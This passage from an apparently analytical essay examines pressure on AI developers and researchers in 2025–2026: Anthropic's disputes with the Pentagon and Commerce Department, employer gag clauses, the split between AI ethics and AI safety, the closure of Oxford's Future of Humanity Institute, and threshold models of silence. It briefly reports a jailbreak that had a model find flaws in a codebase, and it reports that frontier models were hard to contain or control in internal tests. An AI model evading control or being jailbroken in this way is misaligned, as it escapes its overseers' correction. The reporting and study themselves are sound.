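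Amodei did back down over tone. In a leaked internal memo, according to The Information, he had suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump money or praise. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He added that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than it had differences. The apology may have been sincere, since he had written the memo within hours of the penalties. But an executive trying to calm a powerful customer would also have apologised, and the statement gave the public a politer account of the dispute than he had given his staff.

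OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government penalised Anthropic. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it accepted the wording about all lawful purposes. The two companies' stated limits were therefore more alike than the government's treatment of them suggests.

### What the courts decided about the penalties

The courts have disagreed on whether the government punished Anthropic for its opinions. Lin, a Biden-appointed federal judge in San Francisco, provisionally blocked the penalties in March and ruled against the government in August. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, but objected that the penalties went much further. Trump's ban, for example, would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

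Lin also had Pentagon records that listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Investigators of political pressure rarely get such a document. In August she concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion in a narrower case. It upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court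 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that the rulings differ partly because Hegseth used two laws and each court considered a different one. Officials may also have had two motives. The Pentagon had a real reason to want a supplier that could not refuse a mission, and the appeals court was entitled to take that seriously. But that reason doesn't explain the remark about the press or a ban that covered an arts agency. Lin's finding of retaliation is a more convincing explanation of the wider penalties.

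In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Pentagon (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Some of the damage probably came from threats that the law did not support. Government lawyers admitted to Lin that a contractor would not lose military work for using Claude on something unrelated, although Hegseth had announced otherwise. A cautious company that read his post in February might have cancelled its contract with Anthropic before the lawyers cleared this up.

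### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm calls this use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to avoid breaking the order.

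Anthropic complied at once but disputed the government's reason. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same flaws, and warned that such a strict standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

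Anthropic also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as the law set out a fair and transparent process. It said this at an awkward time, even though it had an obvious interest in dropping the idea.

The process was not transparent. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

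Officials probably issued the order because they were worried about hacking, as they said, and not as more revenge against Anthropic, which was suing the government at the time. DW reported that Washington also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The earlier dispute may still have affected how officials acted on their worry, because OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a legal order.

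The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* said that the filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore made its product somewhat worse to get it back on the market, even though it thought the original safeguards were good enough. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

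Anthropic called the June order a "misunderstanding", which was much milder than its language in February, when it accused the Pentagon of intimidation. It may have learned to be careful, but the cases also differed. The June order concerned a safety problem that a company like Anthropic could hardly dismiss, and fixing that problem was the quickest way to get the models back.

### Changes to safety policy, neutrality work and donations

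On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave his ultimatum, Anthropic published a weaker version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding which safeguards more powerful models need. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version no longer commits it to pausing if competitors do not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

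Competition explains Anthropic's change to its rules on training new models much better than Pentagon pressure does, even though the dates coincide. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for surveillance and weapons, and the change did nothing to meet that demand. The government did contribute indirectly by not acting on safety. Anthropic also cited this lack of federal action, and a company would find it easier to keep a promise to pause if the law required the same of its rivals.

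Political pressure probably had more influence on Anthropic's work on neutrality. In November 2025, a few weeks after Sacks's attack, it published a test that gives a chatbot pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether it helps both equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to trust Claude. It also had a commercial reason, because in July Trump had barred federal agencies from buying partisan chatbots.

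The attack does not explain all of this work. In his October statement Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most major competitors. Anthropic was already reporting on political bias in the documents it published with new models. The attack probably gave the company a reason to do more of this work and to publicise it.

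Anthropic's political donations went against the administration's wishes. In February 2026 it announced $20 million for Public First, a network that supports candidates of both parties who favour safety rules. Anthropic said that opponents of such rules were already spending heavily, which is consistent with one of them, Leading the Future, having started six months earlier. A company that mainly wanted to please Trump would have spent the money differently or not spent it at all.

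### The training delay and the doubts of employees

Forlini notes that Amodei joined other industry leaders in warning loudly about AI in September 2026. He did so while Anthropic was still waiting for the appeals court's decision and preparing to sell shares to the public, and while officials were attacking EA by name. The pressure had not frightened the company into silence. Sacks might answer that warnings about AI also help Anthropic's business if they lead to rules that suit it.

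Amodei went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

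Anthropic gave up more by making the announcement than it would have by issuing a warning, because it gave its competitors some time to catch up. But the slowdown was small. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Employees seem to have been more worried than the company's announcement suggests. On 24 November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or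 hold back.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. That is compatible with Axios's report, since people can lose confidence gradually. Still, the public first heard about the extent of the doubts from journalists. Security, competition and the planned share sale all give a company reasons to keep such doubts private, so Anthropic could have done so without any government involvement.

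### What OpenAI and Anthropic let their staff say

An employer can restrict its researchers more directly than the government can. OpenAI's old exit agreements are the best-documented case. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

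Limits on publication are harder to judge. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for powerful AI, left in October 2024 partly because he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He added that some limits were reasonable in a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's rules. His account is credible because he was fair to his former employer, but he describes heavy review, not the suppression of a particular finding.

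In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that their team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Other sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had defended the subpoenas to nonprofits, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects. He added that it should also build solutions, not just publish research on problems, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world. OpenAI pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's work.

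Anthropic has used gag clauses too. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that some severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. He said that Anthropic was removing these promises, had never tied them to shares people had earned, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed.

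The government did not impose either company's restrictions. OpenAI's threat was harsher because it could cost people money they had already earned, while Anthropic's clauses apparently covered fewer people. But both companies changed their practices only after outsiders began asking questions about such agreements, and both still decide which of their researchers' findings to publish.

### Whether commercial strength made Anthropic more independent

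One reading of these events is that Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its military agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That was about 1.4% of its sales, which were running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. For a start-up with annual sales of $150 million, the same contract would have been worth two-thirds of sales, and its founders might well have found a way to accept "all lawful uses".

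But a large company also has more to lose. Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's business with every military contractor, which was worth far more than the contract itself. Amazon and Google, for example, supply Anthropic with computing power and also work for the Pentagon. Money helps explain how Anthropic could keep paying lawyers and staff during months of litigation, but not why it wanted to resist when OpenAI, which was also rich, made a deal within hours.

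Anthropic's founders and employees probably explain more of its refusal to give up the two exceptions. The company told Lin's court that doing so would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". Employees who had joined because of that identity could have left for a competitor, and the safety researchers among them would have been hard to replace. Anthropic also had courts willing to hear its case. Without Lin's order in March, it might have lost its customers while still holding to its principles.

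The opposite reading is that depending on the government made Anthropic cautious. Some of its public language supports this, including the praise for Vance and the apology for the memo. It has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. But Anthropic wanted to work with the government long before the dispute, and Amodei believes that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, so much of what looks like flattery may be sincere.

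On balance, Anthropic became more careful about how it spoke to the government but did not give up the positions that had caused the trouble. It kept both military exceptions, its support for safety laws and its public warnings. Its largest retreat, weakening its scaling policy, had more to do with competitors than with officials.

It is harder to know whether the pressure changed Anthropic's research. The company has continued to publish awkward material, including an investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. But outsiders cannot see which projects it decided not to start or how other companies responded to the penalties. A smaller developer that saw Anthropic lose business in March may have quietly signed whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

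## How the divide between AI ethics and AI safety affects what gets studied

Researchers also take cues from colleagues about which projects are worth starting. Most researchers who study harm from AI belong to one of two communities. AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. AI safety researchers mostly study how more advanced systems could escape control, deceive people or help someone cause a catastrophe. The two communities publish in different places and use different methods, and some of their best-known members have publicly attacked each other's priorities.

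### How both fields became political

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that the accuracy of face-analysis software depended on people's skin colour and gender. In 2019 another team found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. The field's two main conferences began in 2018.

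AI ethics deals with race, gender and the power of large companies, which already divided American politics, so the field soon came to be seen as left-wing. This hurt it in 2025, when American and British officials removed fairness from their testing bodies' priorities but left most safety research in place.

Many critics on the left saw AI safety as a movement of transhumanists with billionaire donors, while Trump's officials saw it as the work of young left-leaning people who wanted to hold back American companies.

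Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the main complaint on each side. Ethics researchers argue that safety research is a distraction, because money and attention spent on unlikely future disasters cannot help the people AI is harming now. Safety researchers object that ethics research asks for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling an engineer what to change in the model.

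*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarises a more personal accusation, that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds who mistake their own priorities for humanity's. In turn, safety advocates sometimes dismiss ethicists as people who deny what AI can do.

The most serious accusation against AI safety is that it descends from eugenics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas of prominent figures in the field through transhumanism to early eugenicists' beliefs about intelligence. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, conclude from this history that the field's neglect of racism is not accidental. The history might help explain what the founders overlooked, but it does not show what today's researchers believe and has no bearing on whether a particular test of a model is sound.

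Some well-known safety advocates have made the neglect look deliberate. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after human extinction other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that AI replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias. Hinton may be right about which threat is greater, but a smaller problem can still deserve many researchers if it is easier to solve or already hurting people.

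### How rarely the two fields meet

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between people in the same field.

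That figure is well above what random labels would produce, but the same would be true of almost any two specialities. The study does not compare safety and ethics with another pair, such as computer vision and translation, so it can't show that this divide is unusually deep. It also classed 51% of the repeat authors as mixed, because their papers contained keywords from both fields.

Some of the other results are closer to chance than they sound. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was still 53% when the field labels were shuffled at random. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were connected, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethicists were at least as far from one another as from safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and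 pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measures the divide by how much papers in each field engage with the other field and how far they combine the two fields' concerns. A language model scored 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences on both measures, along with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers.

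The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. The attacks came disproportionately from ethics papers. The "disengaged" label includes papers that keep to an unrelated subject, such as one on image recognition that never mentions ethics, so it does not imply a refusal to engage. The public quarrel is a poor guide to the research, since fewer than one paper in a hundred is confrontational.

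### What safety researchers publish

The same two researchers had earlier reviewed safety research on its own, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added more papers by following citations, and kept 383 papers. Of their eight types of risk, the papers most often addressed noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail, and least often addressed undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. They concluded that the field is much broader than existential risk and continues older traditions of safety engineering.

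This result is partly due to the search terms, which were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align". The search was bound to pick up many engineers who make image classifiers robust and may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. It also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place.

Silva and Oduro defined safety much more narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, and another classified the remaining 8,374 papers in more detail. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

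| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all accepted papers, 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers, 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Largest topics | Interpretability (761), red-teaming (422), alignment training (398) | Privacy (949), fair allocation of things like jobs and loans (883), stereotypes and social bias (690) |
| Share of the field in those three topics | 72% | 60% |
| Relies on automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
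| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Interpretability research works out what happens inside a model, red-teaming attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment training teaches a model to behave as intended. The 72% is high, but ethics research is also concentrated, with 60% of its papers in three of 20 topics.

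Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers at these conferences (1.3%) were mainly about models that scheme or deceive, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or controlling untrustworthy models. Yet these are the dangers that safety advocates talk about most in public.

However, the conferences are a poor measure of how much of this work exists. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, company reports and government tests, where much research on dangerous capabilities appears. They also gave each paper only one main topic, so they could have counted a paper on stopping a chatbot from helping with bioweapons only as red-teaming.

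Paper counts only weakly support the complaint that safety distracts from ethics. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed roughly the same. At the conferences on machine learning and language, though, their share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, well below safety's share. These counts don't measure money or politicians' attention, which the complaint is mostly about.

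Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro's definitions usually counted research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this problem and also checked the papers' wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

In a few of these papers, researchers found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, can harm people who write in African American English. They published the findings as ethics research, so an engineer who follows only safety research could build a filter without learning of the problem.

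Harding and Kirk-Giannini would address this by broadening the definition of AI safety. They argue that it includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and that people should judge projects on their merits. They write that many safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but do not act on it.

Merging the two fields could also make things worse for AI ethics, which has less money. One researcher said of a conference meant to unite them that "the safety groups have money and presence". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a more modest proposal, that the fields work together on problems they already share, such as understanding how models reach their answers, and remain free to disagree about the rest.

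### The claim that close networks narrow the field's thinking

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions to study how AI safety's culture sustains itself. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

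They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good, joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate AI's future. The student then takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading forum members' research on making such models safer. By then, much of what the student knows about AI risk has come from people who already agreed it was the most important problem. If the same people also make the forecasts, award the prizes and give the career advice, a mistaken assumption could survive for a long time because few people able to challenge it ever join.

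*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, supports parts of this account. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective site for research, people must earn the trust of existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough. In the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers often work with, live with or date people at the groups that fund or compete with them. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at ordinary conferences. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article's criticism is more credible because Transformer depends on the same main funder as much of the field.

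One result of the divide may be research fads. Mechanistic interpretability is the detailed study of a model's internal calculations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

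The divide may also lead to weaker checking of research claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and only one person coded them. Independent replication is also uncommon in other parts of computer science, so the field's social ties may not be the cause.

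The biggest weakness of Ahmed and colleagues' argument is its lack of a comparison. They deliberately left out the ethics community, so they cannot show that safety researchers are more closed than others. Particle physicists and medieval historians also train their successors and decide which questions matter. The forums and prizes Ahmed and colleagues chose are also where effective altruism is strongest, while most of the peer-reviewed research covered in *AI Safety for Everyone* comes from a much wider group of engineers.

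Close networks also have benefits. AI safety was a tiny field for about a decade, and people who trusted one another could share results quickly. Forum discussions can be more detailed than peer review, which is slow and increasingly done by chatbots. Safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, so the field is less isolated than when Ahmed and colleagues studied it.

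### Why so much work goes into so few topics

The field's culture does not explain well why research concentrates on three topics. If shared fears of catastrophe decided what people published, there would be many more than 28 papers on scheming models and biological weapons. Some of the most worried researchers avoid conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

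Practical incentives fit the numbers better. A doctoral student can download a model, attack it or study its internal workings, and get a measurable result within months. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that universities may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability. Few students could safely test whether a chatbot helps people make a virus, and conference organisers might not want to publish the details.

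*Studying People to Study AI* provides the best direct evidence on incentives. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why so few studies of AI's harms involve human participants. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on careers and on publication averaged only about 1. One researcher said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000.

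These answers may understate social pressure, because a lack of time is easier to admit than a fear of what colleagues will think. The interviews include several cases of it. One woman avoided studies with human participants because she expected theorists to dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student planned to include social questions in a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to a sceptical adviser. Advisers like this pass on their own training, and the technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less than the other respondents.

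A considered judgement about which risks are greatest could explain why safety researchers leave discrimination to others, but not why interpretability gets 761 papers and biological risk gets one, unless researchers see interpretability as a tool against many dangers at once. Bo and colleagues also found less disagreement about risk than there appears to be in public. Technical, social and governance researchers rated the severity of four scenarios similarly, and each group on average rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. But most participants had attended a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so they were probably unusually open to each other's concerns.

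Employers can also narrow the range of research. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. People who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. The account describes self-censorship, but it comes from one anonymous source and covers one company.

Since 2025, safety groups have also had a political reason to keep their distance from ethics. A group that studies racial bias risks the Trump administration's hostility to the subject, whereas research on hacking appeals to both parties. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list protection from political polarisation among the possible benefits of ignoring the other field. A group that dropped useful work for this reason would be showing reputational caution, but none of these studies documents a case. Research on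 race also stayed at 5–7% of ethics papers through 2025, though researchers had begun many of that year's papers before Trump returned to office.

Counts of published papers show what researchers study but not why, so they cannot settle which cause matters most. An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could write 100 proposals, each in two versions, one that calls the problem bias and one that calls it a failure of alignment, and randomly assign each reviewer one version. If reviewers scored the alignment version higher, the label would be influencing their judgement. Interviews with people who left the field would also help, since these people have less reason to protect it.

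### Whether a scandal closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The accusation of eugenics came to focus on Nick Bostrom in January 2023, when he apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Torres, who had found the email, and other critics treated it as evidence about the motives behind concern for humanity's long-term future. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024, though the institute's troubles began before the scandal.

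The fuller sequence comes mainly from Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* and the closing statement on the institute's website.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Faculty of Philosophy gets a new chair. Several FHI staff later say that relations worsened from then on |
| Late 2020 | Oxford freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigns. His letter criticising Bostrom's management later reaches the faculty |
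| Late 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried, a promising source of money, goes bankrupt |
| 9 January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the old email with an apology. Oxford suspends and investigates him |
| August 2023 | The university clears Bostrom, who returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The freeze alone could have ended FHI, because its researchers had temporary contracts and, without new money or staff, they would all eventually have left. Readers made this point in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* when the news broke. Bostrom had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out", and told Ough that he wished he had closed it in 2019 or 2020.

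There is plenty of evidence that FHI and its faculty clashed over administration. FHI's staff once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant paid into their account. The faculty had complaints too. FHI forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Staff also used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

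Most of these details come from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined an interview, and the university issued only a short general statement. *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, in the Oxford Times, noted that Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, blamed "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in the institute's final report. In an excerpt that Pablo (2024) posted as *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg warned that the report would be neither unbiased nor complete. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quoted the report's admission that FHI had put too little effort into university politics.

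Like FHI, the Global Priorities Institute was a young institute in the same faculty that studied big questions and had ties to effective altruism. It was still open when Ough wrote in late 2024, so the faculty was not simply removing everyone with such ideas. But the Global Priorities Institute did more conventional academic work than FHI, and its director had not been through a scandal. We can't tell from its survival which of these differences mattered.

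The scandal may have hurt FHI by making it harder to rescue. FHI's senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept charge of research, moving the institute to the physics faculty or a college, or leaving Oxford. During the investigation, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work, and the university refused to discuss the institute's future with his staff because it was a matter for the director. FHI lost about seven months as a result, and any new host would have had to consider the publicity.

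The timing also gives some reason for suspicion. The faculty decided not to renew the contracts within months of Bostrom's return, and an embarrassed university might well prefer to give administrative reasons. But nobody has produced a document or a witness linking the decision to the email. FHI staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but they didn't cite the scandal as the motive. At a farewell gathering, Toby Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

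The scandal probably did not cause FHI to close, though it may have removed the institute's last chance of survival. Research on FHI's subjects continued at Oxford, where Ord went on to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

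## Why researchers stay silent about views they share, and how silence ends

Researchers who avoid a topic because of what colleagues might think may be wrong about those colleagues' opinions. If most people in a department privately worry about AI but each assumes the others would laugh, nobody raises the subject, and the silence seems to confirm what everyone assumed. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Two later theories, one about revolutions and one that uses riots as its main example, help explain how such a silence lasts and why it can end suddenly.

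### Why people hide views that many others hold

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of how others might react. It goes further than self-censorship, which only means withholding a view. A researcher who fears AI and says nothing about it at lunch is censoring herself, but if she also joins in the jokes about doomsayers, she is falsifying her preference and giving worried colleagues another reason to keep quiet.

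*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell in January 1979, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Many Iranians hid their dislike of the Shah while the opposition looked weak, so neither the CIA nor the revolutionaries knew how little support he had.

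In Kuran's model, a person choosing a side in public weighs reputation against integrity. Each side rewards its supporters, and a larger side can reward them more. But people also dislike saying what they don't believe, and the further it is from their real view, the more they dislike it. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one person among millions changes almost nothing.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a researcher earns 10 points multiplied by the share of the field on her side, plus up to 4 points for honesty. Let *S* be the share of researchers who warn about AI in public, and let *x* be how worried she privately is, from 0 to 1. She will join the warnings if:

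10*S* + 4*x* > 10(1 − *S*) + 4(1 − *x*)

This simplifies to *S* > 0.7 − 0.4*x*. A fully convinced researcher speaks up once more than 30% of the field has done so, while a half-convinced one waits for more than 50%. If every researcher were fully convinced but nobody had spoken yet, they would all stay silent. The same pressure leads a researcher with no worries to issue warnings once more than 70% of the field is doing so.

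### One speaker or a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such decisions add up across a group. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to 100 researchers deciding whether to say publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

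Suppose each of 100 researchers has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, then the one with a threshold of 2, until all 100 have spoken.

If the researcher with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first researcher would still speak, but nobody would be willing to speak second, so the process would end with one speaker. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably still describe the first group as an alarmed profession, but would describe this one as sensible researchers with one unreasonable colleague.

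The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has spoken by step *t*, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone who is willing to speak at that level has already done so.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When most thresholds were close to 25, no more than about six people out of 100 acted. As he spread the thresholds out while keeping the average at 25, the number who acted suddenly jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

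Public silence is therefore weak evidence of what people privately believe. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme example of a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Each member would speak as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone ends up speaking, even though its members are far less willing on average.

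Silent researchers do not necessarily agree with the ones who speak. Someone who thinks fears of extinction are nonsense may never speak, however many others do, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from someone who shares those fears but is waiting for others to speak first.

### What the threshold model leaves out

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, so his model doesn't show whether a researcher is quiet because of an employer, a funder, fear of ridicule or honest doubt. It also includes only two choices, speaking or staying silent, whereas a real researcher can hedge, write under a pseudonym or talk to a journalist off the record.

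People pay more attention to their friends than to others, which the simplest version of the model ignores. Granovetter gives the example of a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have acted. If everyone counts equally, that person holds back. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends have acted, and each friend counts double, the person perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. Friendship can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team added social ties to the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in their simulations was a single rioter.

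Macy and Evtushenko also questioned the assumption that people know their thresholds exactly and never act on a whim. They gave each person a small chance of acting too early or too late, and let people change their minds afterwards. One missing person then mattered much less, because somebody would usually fill the gap by accident. The collapse from 100 speakers to one is therefore partly a result of assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko still agreed with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of activity that doesn't match what its members want. They also noted that his original article did not test the model on real events.

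### How health researchers reacted to an attack from Congress

Models can show that silence might hide agreement, but they can't measure how often scientists hold back. A study of American health researchers provides some figures. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed cancelling five National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes.

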